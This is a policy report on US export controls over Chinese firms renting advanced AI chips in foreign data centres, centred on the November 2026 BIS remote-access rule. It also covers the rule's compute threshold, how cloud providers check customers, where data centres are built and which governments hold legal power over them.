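A company that cannot buy an H100 chip can still rent one from a data-centre operator in another country. Its engineers upload their data and programs and download the results, while the chips stay in the operator's racks. Many businesses use AI chips this way because the cloud provider buys, powers and repairs the machines and charges by the hour. Chinese developers had an extra reason to rent, because US export law mostly did not apply to rented chips until November 2026.

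### Why export law left rental alone

Export controls apply when an item moves or changes hands, and neither appears to happen when a Malaysian operator rents out a chip. BIS took this view in a January 2009 advisory opinion, concluding that supplying computing capacity over a network fell outside its regulations. It repeated the view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

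According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), BIS was trying to solve practical problems for early cloud companies. If a customer used rented computers to create sensitive technical data and then sent the data abroad, BIS regarded the customer, not the cloud provider, as the exporter. In 2014 it added that letting people abroad use software on a provider's server was not an export unless they downloaded it. Companies that sell software over the internet could then grow quickly without checking each log-in against the export rules.

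BIS left these opinions in place when it restricted AI chips in October 2022. A year later it extended the licence requirement to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. A Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary then needed a licence to buy a server, but could lease the same server from a local company for years without one. In May 2025 BIS warned that a supplier might need a licence if it knew that a Chinese customer would use the chips to train models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, but ordinary commercial rental remained lawful.

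BIS repeated the distinction in June 2026. Its decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule had left some doubt about whether Chinese subsidiaries still needed licences. BIS confirmed that they did, because the requirement predated that rule. *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026) reports that lawyers considered this more a clarification than a new restriction. But according to *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items*, BIS also said that genuine data-centre operators who otherwise followed the regulations did not have to stop using the chips they had.

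### What Chinese companies rented

The early deals were often small. Reuters found in August 2024 that Shenzhen University had spent 200,000 yuan, about $28,000, on an Amazon cloud account with access to A100s and H100s. The university went through a Chinese intermediary company, which was Amazon's direct customer.

Later deals involved whole clusters. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four engineers had flown with 60 hard drives of training data to Malaysia, where their Chinese employer had rented about 300 servers. In November the newspaper traced about 2,300 Blackwell chips from an American server maker to Indosat, an Indonesian telecoms company whose customer was the Shanghai AI developer INF Tech. The Financial Times reported in December that Tencent had gained access to most of the 15,000 Blackwell chips of Datasection, a Japanese company. In March 2026 the Wall Street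 Journal described plans by ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, to use about 36,000 B200 chips in Malaysia through a firm called Aolani Cloud. Megaspeed was another large supplier.

The Blackwell chips in the Indosat, Datasection and Aolani deals, if all delivered, would have the combined arithmetic speed of about 120,000 H100s, roughly a sixth of Huawei's estimated output for 2026. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad in total. Smuggled servers leave traces in Chinese customs records, but rented ones never enter China, so they don't appear in the trade figures that Nanos and colleagues used to detect smuggling.

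### The Remote Access Security Act

Members of Congress have tried since 2024 to bring chip rental under export law. The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access to the activities the government can control under the Export Control Reform Act, alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The bill covers a foreign person who uses an item under US jurisdiction over a network from another location, if the Secretary of Commerce decides that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy.

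The House of Representatives passed an earlier version in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The House passed the present bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. Senators from both parties had introduced a matching bill a month earlier, and the Senate sent it to its banking committee. Nanos and colleagues still listed the act among upcoming legislation on 4 December 2026.

The act would not restrict anyone until BIS decided which items and customers need licences. Latham & Watkins point out that BIS could require them for much more than AI chips. The Senate bill, which gives some idea of the priorities, mentions training AI models that could help people acquire weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks or conduct surveillance that undermines human rights.

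Supporters of the bill, including Senator Dave McCormick, one of its sponsors, argued that BIS had no authority to require a licence for remote access. That argument became awkward for the government ten months after the House vote, when BIS issued a rule on remote access without waiting for the Senate.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

The rule adds section 744.24 to the Export Administration Regulations. It restricts the supply of chips rather than remote access to them. A company needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips, servers or related software if it knows they are going to a data centre that will supply a large amount of computing to Chinese companies. The requirement applies to foreign data centres everywhere, though whether that includes satellites depends partly on space law.

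Suppose an operator in Japan orders 1,000 B200s and plans to lease them to a Singapore company that belongs to a group in Beijing. Most shipments to five countries now need a licence, but Japan is not one of them, so only the remote-access control matters. Under that control, the supplier needs a licence if it has "knowledge" of the planned use. In export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can infer it if a company deliberately avoids finding out, so the supplier can't protect itself by not asking who the tenants are. BIS says data centres and exporters must check their customers thoroughly, including for direct and indirect Chinese ownership.

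The rule applies despite the tenant's Singapore address, because the test also depends on where its ultimate parent has its headquarters. The test uses headquarters rather than place of incorporation, which matters for Chinese technology groups because Alibaba and Tencent are both incorporated in the Cayman Islands. The rule also applies to the other arms-embargoed countries and Macau. It covers indirect access too, so the operator cannot avoid it by leasing the chips to a reseller that it knows will supply the computing to the Beijing group.

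The rule applies only to leases that exceed 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, the combined TPP of all the relevant chips. A thousand B200s, at about 36,000 TPP each, total three times that. Splitting them equally among four buildings would put each building below the limit, but the rule counts "linked data centres" together. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities whose networks let them share resources, balance work and copy data as a unified whole. The firm suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping computing for Chinese customers separate from the rest.

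BIS may also count small customers together. The rule's introduction refers in one place to supplying "an entity" and in another to supplying "companies". Ten Chinese companies with 100 H100s each in the same data centre would exceed the limit if BIS adds up their chips, but each would be well below it if BIS counts them separately.

Commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which products or videos to show someone, are exempt because BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. The exemption is valuable to ByteDance and to Chinese online retailers, but it depends on what the customer does with the chips, and the same B200 can switch from training a recommender to training a language model within a day. Even if the customer keeps its promise to use the chips only for recommenders, moving that work abroad frees its chips in China for other uses.

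If a supplier needs a licence, the government reviews the application case by case. Here it treats renting more leniently than owning, because a Chinese subsidiary that wants to buy chips for its own data centre outside China faces a presumption of denial.

The obligation continues after delivery. If the Japanese operator first leases its chips to a local carmaker and two years later to the Beijing group, it needs a licence for the second lease, even if it bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export. BIS can require this licence because a change of end use or end user counts as an in-country transfer, even if the chip doesn't move.

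Operators that already supplied Chinese companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November 2026, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". This threat is strong against an operator that needs more NVIDIA chips for a planned expansion, but weaker against one that has all the chips it wants, at least until those chips become obsolete.

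### How much computing the limit allows

Fewer chips fit under the limit as each chip becomes more powerful. The table's power figures are for eight-chip servers and exclude cooling and networking outside the server.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the limit | Servers | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 | 301 | about 2.0 MW |
| H100 | 15,832 | 758 | 95 | about 1.0 MW |
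| B200 | about 36,000 | about 334 | 42 | about 0.6 MW |

The three clusters have the same total arithmetic speed, because TPP already accounts for the speed of each chip. Dividing 12,000,000 by 16 bits gives 750,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Suppose that the cluster achieves 40% of its peak, a reasonable figure for a well-run one, and works without interruption for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds):

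7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Using 8-bit numbers for all the work, at the same 40%, would double the total. With 16-bit numbers, a cluster at the limit would need about 13 months to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

The large reported rentals were far above this limit. Indosat's 2,300 Blackwell chips would be about seven times the limit if each had the TPP of a B200, and ByteDance's planned 36,000 would be more than a hundred times the limit. A university that needs a few dozen chips can still rent them freely. The limit is less than half the 26.9 million TPP that the Diffusion Rule would have let a small buyer import in a year.

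But the rule limits the size of the cluster, not how long a customer can use it. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million H800 hours to train V3 on 2,048 chips, a cluster with 2.7 times the TPP that the rule allows. On 757 chips, just under the limit, the same number of chip-hours would take about five months instead of about two. A Chinese developer could therefore still train a model of that size on rented chips without a licence if it accepted the longer training time. Training one of today's largest models this way would take too long to be useful.

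### What a cloud provider can check

BIS cannot watch thousands of data centres, so the rule relies on companies to know their customers, as laws against money laundering rely on banks. Heim, Fist and colleagues developed this idea in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), proposing that cloud providers secure the AI systems on their machines, keep records for the government, verify what customers do and, in some cases, cut off those who break the rules. Providers are well placed to do this because they control the chips and already measure their use for billing.

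In January 2024 BIS proposed a broader rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. It had not finalized the rule when President Biden left office a year later. Section 744.24 does not require providers to report every large training run, but they can hardly comply without recording who uses how many chips.

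A provider can calculate a customer's aggregate TPP in seconds, since it knows how many chips of each type the customer is using. It can also see the customer's account name, payment method, login locations and volume of data transferred. Chips that train a model usually run at a steady, high load and exchange a lot of data with one another, while the load from inference rises and falls with users' requests. These patterns help a provider guess the type of work, although an unusual workload can mislead it.

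Providers generally cannot read the customer's code or data. Contracts and privacy law restrict their access, and encryption can make it impossible. NVIDIA's recent chips can keep a customer's work encrypted even from the owner of the server. The provider of such a machine could count the chips but would struggle to tell a recommender system from a language model.

Ownership is even harder to check. Latham & Watkins suggests that companies screen customers by location and internet address, control who can log in, and keep records of access. A customer in Shanghai can get around the location check by sending its traffic through a server in Singapore. The customer can also rent through another company, as Shenzhen University did, or set up a local company. The Chinese company in the suitcase case reportedly created a Malaysian firm with local directors when the data-centre operator became nervous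 about renting to it. Its staff also carried the data by hand, so monitoring the network for large uploads from China would not have detected the transfer.

Commercial incentives also affect how carefully a provider checks its customers. A large American cloud company has many other customers and a lot to lose if BIS stops its exports. A small operator that borrowed money to build a data centre for one Chinese tenant could go bankrupt if it lost that tenant, so it has a reason not to investigate. BIS's broad definition of knowledge is meant to cover this kind of deliberate ignorance, but proving it takes investigators, and BIS has few of them.

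### The first weeks

Suppliers reacted before the government had penalised anyone under the rule. Nanos and colleagues note that after NVIDIA halted server shipments to the four South-East Asian countries on the high-risk list, Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order. TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026) cites the Financial Times as reporting that NVIDIA and its partners were still working out how to comply.

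Banks also suspended $500 million in credit for a project linked to ByteDance, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia suspends server shipments to 4 countries, FT says* (2026). Operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their NVIDIA chips. By early December, SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

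These losses are not all due to section 744.24. The licence requirement for the five countries began on the same day and also affects operators with no Chinese customers, and nobody has separated the two effects. Some of the delayed business may also resume once companies understand the rules. AIAIAI.FYI's *Nvidia pauses server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026) reported that an executive had complained to the Financial Times about the lack of guidance on how to apply for a licence, although the 90-day period had already started.

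China's Commerce Ministry warned on 17 November that it would take countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

### Legal authority

BIS has clear power to restrict a shipment because of what the buyer will do with the goods. Its claim over chips already abroad is easier to dispute, because an operator in Japan that changes tenants still keeps, runs and repairs the same chips. The dispute is over whether the tenant becomes a new "end user" or is only buying a service, and BIS had sided with cloud companies on that question since 2009. Wiley's lawyers think the rule narrows the old position considerably but does not entirely overturn it.

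The government calls the control a "logical extension" of existing ones. Chinese companies already needed a licence to obtain the chips through a foreign subsidiary, and BIS argues that they should not be able to get the same computing power by renting. This is a convincing argument for the policy, since a long lease of a whole cluster gives the tenant most of what an owner has. But it doesn't show that Congress gave BIS the power to impose the control, and the House's vote for a bill to grant that power suggests that many members thought BIS lacked it. Morrison Foerster also consider the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals contestable. Operators would have a good defence if BIS tried to punish them for deals that its own opinions had seemed to permit.

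A legal challenge would still be difficult. Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the usual procedure for contesting regulations in court, so a company would have to argue that BIS had exceeded its powers altogether or violated the Constitution. Most large operators also depend on BIS for future licences, which gives them good reason not to sue it.

The rule's origin was also unusual. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security [BIS], 2026) says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written.

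### Where the work could go

A Chinese developer can try to split its work among several unrelated operators, each below the limit. The provision on linked data centres makes splitting harder within one company's network. It may also apply when the customer connects clusters that belong to different operators, but those operators would not necessarily know about each other. Splitting hampers training because the chips have to exchange data constantly and connections between distant sites are slow. It hardly affects inference, because separate copies of a model can answer questions on a few chips each in Jakarta and Osaka. SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may move training to China and run inference overseas, which is consistent with this difference.

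Switching to a cloud company from another country does not avoid the rule. A French or Korean provider needs a licence just as an American one does if its chips fall under US jurisdiction, and the foreign direct product rule covers nearly all advanced chips made outside China. The realistic alternative is a provider with Chinese chips. Huawei would like to supply such providers, but it cannot yet meet demand at home, and BIS warned in May 2025 that using its Ascend chips could violate US export rules. For the next few years, Chinese developers are more likely to end up with less computing power or pay more for it.

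Some defenders of rental think the United States is giving up a useful form of control. A provider can cut off a rented cluster if relations worsen or the tenant misuses it, but a seller cannot recall a chip already shipped to Shenzhen. American companies also earn money from the rent and may learn something about what Chinese developers are doing. However, the tenant can download the finished model before the provider cuts off access, and the provider learns little if the work is encrypted. The argument is stronger for inference, because a service that depends on rented chips stops when the provider disconnects them.

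The rule's largest gap is inside the United States, because Section 744.24 applies only to exports and to transfers in foreign countries. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may lawfully build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The Remote Access Security Act could cover those chips, since it would regulate a foreign person's access wherever the hardware is. Until Congress passes it, a Chinese company can in principle rent a larger cluster in Texas than in Malaysia without an export licence, although American officials can inspect the Texas site much more easily.

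## Where data centres are built and who has power over them

A data centre's location determines whose police can enter it, but the company that runs it and the chips inside may be subject to another government's laws. Most of the world's AI computing avoids this complication because American companies run it in the United States, so the difficult cases are data centres in other countries.

### The geography of AI computing

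The best current estimate, from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, is that 72% of the world's new AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States, about 10% in China and the remaining 18% in all other countries. Nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, so Epoch AI tracks them in customs records, then adds an estimate of China's own production. The American share is growing and reached 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Sun Media's *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on the estimate. China has about 18% of the chips by number, but they are less powerful on average.

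Customs records show which country a chip entered, not where it went afterwards, so they are least reliable for smuggled chips. China's true share may be somewhat higher than 10%.

An older Epoch AI estimate, from May 2025, relied instead on a database of publicly reported AI clusters. It put about three-quarters of their computing power in the United States and 15% in China. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that such a dataset covered only 10–20% of global performance. Epoch AI also examines satellite images and building permits, and its site-by-site database now covers 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, according to its *AI data centers*. Customs records and public reports give nearly the same American share, so that number is fairly reliable, but the Chinese share is less certain.

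Individual sites differ just as much. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The European Union has less than 5% of the world's AI compute. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, finds that one Amazon site in Indiana appears to have more computing power than all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined.

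Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Some of their data centres are abroad, which gives the US government a claim to computing power outside its borders.

### Three legal holds on one building

A government can have legal power over a data centre because the building is on its territory, one of its companies operates it, or its export law covers the chips.

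The state that hosts a data centre has the most direct power over it. It can send in inspectors, seize machines, cut off the electricity and tax the operator. It can also require the operator to take on local partners or keep certain data in the country.

A company's nationality matters because international law lets a state regulate its own companies' conduct abroad. The best-known American example is the CLOUD Act of 2018, which requires providers subject to US jurisdiction to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data are stored. Prosecutors still need a warrant or another valid order, which the provider can challenge in court. The act settled a dispute then before the Supreme Court, in which Microsoft argued that a 2013 US warrant did not reach emails it stored in Dublin. The act also allows agreements under which police in another country can ask American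 providers for data directly, and the United Kingdom and Australia have signed them. China also has laws that compel its companies to disclose data stored abroad.

The CLOUD Act covers data, so the US government cannot use it to order Microsoft to switch off a customer's chips in Dublin. To do that, the government would have to use sanctions or export law.

American export conditions still apply to chips after they change hands, whoever runs the data centre. They cover more data centres than controls based on a company's nationality, because even a data centre with a local owner and operator usually depends on American chips. American officials cannot enter a foreign data centre to enforce the conditions, so they rely mainly on the operator's need for more chips later.

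These powers can conflict. Suppose an American cloud company has a data centre in Frankfurt and leases 1,000 H100s there to the German subsidiary of a Beijing group. An American court issues a warrant for the tenant's files, which include personal data about its German customers. The CLOUD Act requires the company to produce them. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a foreign court order is not in itself a valid reason to send personal data out of the EU unless an international agreement supports it. The company may have to break one law to obey the other. The 1,000 chips also have a combined TPP of about 15.8 million, above the limit of 12 million in the November 2026 rule on rented computing, so the company needs a licence to keep supplying them. If BIS refuses, the company has to stop, even if its contract under German law obliges it to continue. It would probably obey the US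 government and argue about damages in Germany, because it needs American permission for much of its future business.

Europeans take seriously the risk that American companies will pass their data to the US government. In June 2025 a French Senate committee asked Microsoft France's legal director whether he could guarantee that the company would never do this with French citizens' data without French consent. He said he could not, but that it had never happened.

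*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) distinguishes between the country where a company is headquartered and the country where the activity takes place. In the AI supply chain it maps, Swiss companies have nine positions, but only one is on Swiss territory. Vietnamese companies have one position, while Vietnamese territory has four. Having a company's headquarters or activity in its country does not by itself give a government control.

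### Who runs the data centres outside the United States

Many governments promote local data centres in the name of "digital sovereignty", meaning control over their own computing and data. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examines who runs these sites. It lists 775 projects in 123 of the 193 countries searched, all outside the United States, with $360 billion of recorded investment. The list runs to the third quarter of 2024 and includes supercomputers, cloud services and sites still in planning. A company counts as the operator if it runs the data centre or provides cloud services there.

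American companies operate 18% of the projects, but that figure counts a small university machine and a billion-dollar campus equally. Weighting each project by its reported investment, as a stand-in for computing power, raises the American share to 48%, or 56% for projects with a reported AI use. Chinese companies operate 5% by investment, and domestic companies in other countries operate 11%.

Richardson and colleagues combine this with an outside estimate that 54% of world computing capacity is in the United States:

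American reach = 0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) = 0.76

The US government might therefore have a legal claim over about 76% of the world's computing capacity, either because it is in the United States or because American companies run it. Epoch AI's newer figures give a higher share for AI compute. If 72% of AI compute is in the United States and Chinese companies run the 10% in China, 18% is in other countries. If American companies run 56% of that 18%, the total is 0.72 + (0.18 × 0.56), or about 82%.

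The 48% figure is a rough estimate. Richardson and colleagues could not identify an operator for 36% of the investment, so the true American share of their sample could be between 48% and 84%. Among projects with a known operator, it is 75%. However, Chinese projects often go unreported, which would inflate the American share. Investment is also an imperfect measure of computing power, because construction costs vary and large buyers get discounts. The researchers began by asking a search tool about each country's "sovereign compute projects", and that wording may have missed ordinary commercial sites. The data also predate the largest deals in the Gulf.

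A legal claim is also stronger over some operators than others. Equinix, which is on the list of American operators, mainly rents space and power to customers who bring their own servers. A US order to Equinix could affect access to the building and its electricity, but would not easily extend to the data on those servers.

The study contains stronger evidence for the reach of export law. In every AI project where the researchers could identify the GPUs, the designs were American.

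### What decides where a data centre goes

Electricity is the factor companies mention most, and they care more about how soon they can get it than about its price. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a 100-megawatt AI data centre over twelve years in ten countries. They estimated that an American site would be worth roughly $10 billion over its life, and calculated how much various changes would reduce that value.

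| Change at an American site | Loss of lifetime value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Doubling of electricity prices | $441 million |
| Loss of typical state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| 20% tariff on servers from Taiwan, partly passed on to buyers | $172 million |
| Extra cooling in a hot climate | $60 million |

Delay is expensive because the site could earn nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. Electricity matters less than many people expect because about 80% of the capital cost is chips and other computing equipment, which cost much the same everywhere.

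A typical data-centre project takes about 22 months from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. Much of the difference comes from waiting for a grid connection, which can take up to seven years in northern Virginia and up to ten in the Netherlands. American developers often generate power from gas on site while they wait. This can save a year or more, but the electricity is more expensive, and delivery times for large turbines have risen to two or three years.

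For poorer countries, expensive capital and foreign customers' distrust are bigger obstacles than the cost of electricity. In *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (2026), Lokshin, a World Bank economist, modelled 85 countries and found that the cost of producing computing power varied by only 12–20% between them. Kyrgyzstan, potentially the cheapest producer, has only 5 megawatts of data-centre capacity and has attracted almost no foreign investment in data centres. If a local company pays ten percentage points more for capital than a large Western cloud company, each hour of chip time costs about $0.29 more, roughly four times the difference in electricity costs among the twenty cheapest producers. Foreign customers' concerns about unstable regulation, weak data protection and hostile governments remove nearly all of the poorer countries' potential exports to rich ones.

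The two models are consistent. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compared countries where large investors are already willing to build, and speed matters most among these countries. Lokshin's results help explain why other countries are not candidates.

Data-localisation laws, which require certain data to stay in the country, also bring some data centres to places that are slow or expensive. These laws mostly affect storage and inference for banks, hospitals and public bodies. A developer can usually train a model elsewhere and copy it to a local site.

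### Local opposition

Neither model captures much of the local opposition to data centres, because Phillips-Robins and colleagues begin timing a project only once it has its major permits. In the United States, opponents often stop projects before that point. Residents object to higher electricity bills, water use, noise and the loss of land, and some object to AI itself.

Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* counted at least 75 American data-centre projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March 2026, about as much as in all of 2025. The next quarter brought 45 more, worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) puts the planned investment halted in the third quarter at $64 billion.

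These totals overstate the loss because they count delayed projects at full value, as if they had been cancelled. By the Carnegie estimate, a one-year delay destroys only about a twentieth of a data centre's value. A developer refused in one county can often build in another, so some of the value may reappear there.

Developers will find it harder to move projects within the United States if whole states block new data centres. In the first six weeks of 2026, state legislators filed more than 300 bills on data centres, and members of both parties proposed statewide moratoria in 14 states. Maine came within one House vote of passing the first. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, later launched a statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centres, the very large ones that serve cloud and AI companies. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) reports that some governments now adopt restrictions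 before any developer has proposed a site. Companies that want to compute in orbit say that not needing local permits there is an advantage.

Opposition has slowed the American data-centre build-out but not yet reversed it. The American share of new AI compute was still rising in the first half of 2026, but the chips that arrived then went into buildings approved much earlier. Any effect of this year's refusals would appear in the figures for 2027 and 2028.

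### Do AI rules move data centres?

Companies have often warned that regulation would drive them away. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, and withdrew the remark within days. In 2024 OpenAI argued that a California safety bill, SB 1047, could push engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The governor vetoed the bill, so nobody could test the prediction. Nobody has reliably measured whether AI safety rules cause data centres to leave a place.

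There is little reason to expect developers to move their chips out of the EU to avoid regulation, because moving would not usually help. The AI Act applies to developers who offer models in the EU, wherever they trained them. A company that moved its training from France to Texas would have the same duties if it still wanted European customers. Complying also costs little compared with delay. In the Carnegie model, a $10 million safety audit would cost about as much as a one-week delay at a 100-megawatt site.

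Rules that depend on where the computing takes place have more effect. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because they used too much electricity and land, and reopened applications on a small scale in 2022. Developers built across the border in Malaysia instead. This is one of the clearest examples of relocation, although Singapore's rule was meant to limit the use of resources rather than to regulate AI.

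American chip controls are the best example of an AI rule changing where computing takes place. Chinese companies could not buy the best chips for use at home, so they rented them in South-East Asia. Some of the data centres there would have opened anyway to serve local users, though nobody has calculated how many. But Chinese developers would have had little commercial reason to lease large clusters in Malaysia and Indonesia if they could have installed the same chips in China.

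Copyright law may give developers another reason to choose carefully where they train models. Getty Images sued Stability AI in London for training an image generator on its photographs, but dropped that claim in 2025 because it could not show that the training had taken place in the United Kingdom. The location of a training run can therefore decide which law applies, though the case does not show that Stability chose its location for that reason.

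### The Gulf

The largest data-centre plans outside the United States and China are in the Gulf. In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 would build. The first major project there, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt data centre for OpenAI and its partners, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. In Saudi Arabia the state-owned company Humain planned 1.9 gigawatts by 2030 and about 6 gigawatts by 2034.

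At full power, the Abu Dhabi campus would use about 44 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, more than 5% of what the Gulf states generated in 2023. Gulf governments can direct state-owned utilities to serve such projects first, which is largely why the Emirates build them so fast.

The approved chips were far fewer than the plans required. Reuters reported in May 2025 that the US might let the Emirates import 500,000 of NVIDIA's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips each. OpenAI's site in Texas uses a little over 200 megawatts for 100,000 similar chips, so 35,000 would need about 70 megawatts, or 1.4% of the planned campus's power. Under separate licences, Microsoft had permission by late 2025 for chips in the Emirates equivalent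 to 81,900 A100s, or about 26,000 H100s, and had installed roughly a quarter of them.

The Commerce Department made its approvals conditional on G42 and Humain meeting strict security and reporting standards. The Emirati government also promised to bring its own rules closer to American ones to prevent chips from being diverted. G42 had already agreed to remove Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. These conditions address smuggling and spying but do little about the physical security of the buildings.

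In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Iranian forces struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE and damaged another in Bahrain. Iran's military also publicly threatened Stargate UAE. Cloud companies normally protect customers by keeping copies of their data in several buildings within a region. This works well against a fire or a power cut, but an enemy with drones can hit several buildings in the same attack.

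Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculated how the war might affect investors. In their peacetime model, an Emirati data centre is worth 3.5% more than an American one. A short war that delays construction by six months makes it worth 1.7% less, and a long war 7.8% less. They assume war insurance costs 0.5% to 1% of the capital investment each year, but they also cite an estimate that the price of this insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold to 5% of the amount insured. An owner that insured the whole investment at that price would pay at least five times what the model assumes, so the loss of value could be considerably larger if prices stayed high.

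Epoch AI judged in April that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz would probably not derail the worldwide build-out, but could slow it and disrupt Gulf investment in AI. The Gulf states are important investors as well as hosts. For example, France and the Emirates are planning a joint data centre worth more than $30 billion.

### Johor

Johor is a Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore. When Singapore stopped approving new data centres, Johor offered land and power close enough to serve the same customers with little delay. DC Byte, a company that tracks the industry, counted about 10 megawatts of data-centre capacity there in 2021 and about 1.6 gigawatts in 2024, although the later figure includes sites under construction and in planning.

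Malaysia is among the developing countries that attract the most data-centre investment, although Lokshin ranks it in the middle for building costs. Connecting to its grid takes under three years, which is faster than in much of Europe. Johor was also close to Singapore's network cables and banks.

Data-centre growth in Malaysia met some of the same resistance as elsewhere. Johor's government set up a committee to review applications in 2024, and within months it had rejected nearly 30% of them, mainly to protect water and electricity supplies. Richardson and colleagues found reports of setbacks at 30% of the Malaysian projects in their sample, compared with 12% worldwide.

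In Johor, different governments can have the three legal holds on a data centre. Malaysia controls permits, land, water and electricity. American companies such as Microsoft are building there, as are companies with Chinese roots. GDS, a large Chinese operator, opened an early campus in Johor, and its international business later became a separate company, DayOne, with headquarters in Singapore. ByteDance became a major tenant in the state. China's legal hold on an operator like DayOne may weaken when its headquarters move abroad, even though the buildings, staff and customers stay the same.

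Johor is outside US territory, and the US government has no authority over a Chinese or Malaysian operator as a company. Its influence there depends on the chips, and since November 2026 most new shipments to Malaysia have needed a licence. For now, this requirement is enough to halt some expansion. Malaysia can still decide what happens to the chips already there, and it has an interest in keeping both American and Chinese customers.

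### Does building abroad extend American influence?

Supporters of building abroad argue that the United States cannot host all the computing the world wants. American grids are short of capacity, opposition to new data centres is growing, and some customers need data centres nearby or must keep their data in their own country. If American companies do not serve these customers, someone else eventually will. A country that relies on American chips, cloud services and software updates also has a reason to stay on good terms with Washington. Richardson and colleagues think authority over American operators could become more important, since export controls will become less effective if other countries develop their own chips.

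Opponents reply that the host country gains power once the company has put its money into a building. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that a country can more easily regulate and negotiate with a company that has invested there than with one that serves it from another continent. They compare a large host to a member of OPEC, the group of oil-exporting states. Even a single-digit percentage of the world's computing power could give the host leverage if it can credibly threaten to take that share offline. They favour building in allied democracies and warn against relying too heavily on the Gulf, where governments have close ties to China and may use AI for surveillance.

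American influence seems strongest where an American company runs the site and the host country wants more chips. Operators replace their chips and servers every three to six years, so a government that seized a site would soon be left with outdated equipment and no supplier. That gives hosts a good reason to keep their promises in normal times. The incentive is weaker in a war or a serious political break, when a host might accept the loss.

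The argument is also weaker for model weights than for chips. If a host government copied the weights of a leading model from a local data centre, the United States could stop sending chips but could not get the weights back. An American company can reduce this risk by training its best models at home and using foreign sites for models whose theft would matter less. That would also leave the host with less influence over how the most capable systems are developed, and governments host data centres partly in the hope of gaining that influence.

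## How capability spreads as models need less compute

Governments restrict chips because of what people can build with them, but each year developers need fewer operations to build an equally capable model. A country without enough chips to match today's best model can match it later with the chips it already has. By then, a developer with more chips has usually used the same improvements to build a better model. Restricting chips therefore delays a rival but doesn't stop it permanently, and the value of the restrictions depends largely on how long the delay lasts.

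### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, model this process with two conversions. The price of hardware determines how many operations a developer's money buys. Algorithmic efficiency, the quality of the training methods, determines how good a model those operations produce:

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

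Here f_h turns money into operations and f_a turns operations into performance. Both have improved quickly. Training a program to classify a standard set of photographs with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

Export controls affect f_h because they make computing operations scarcer or more expensive for their targets. They have little effect on f_a, since better methods spread through papers, code and people changing jobs.

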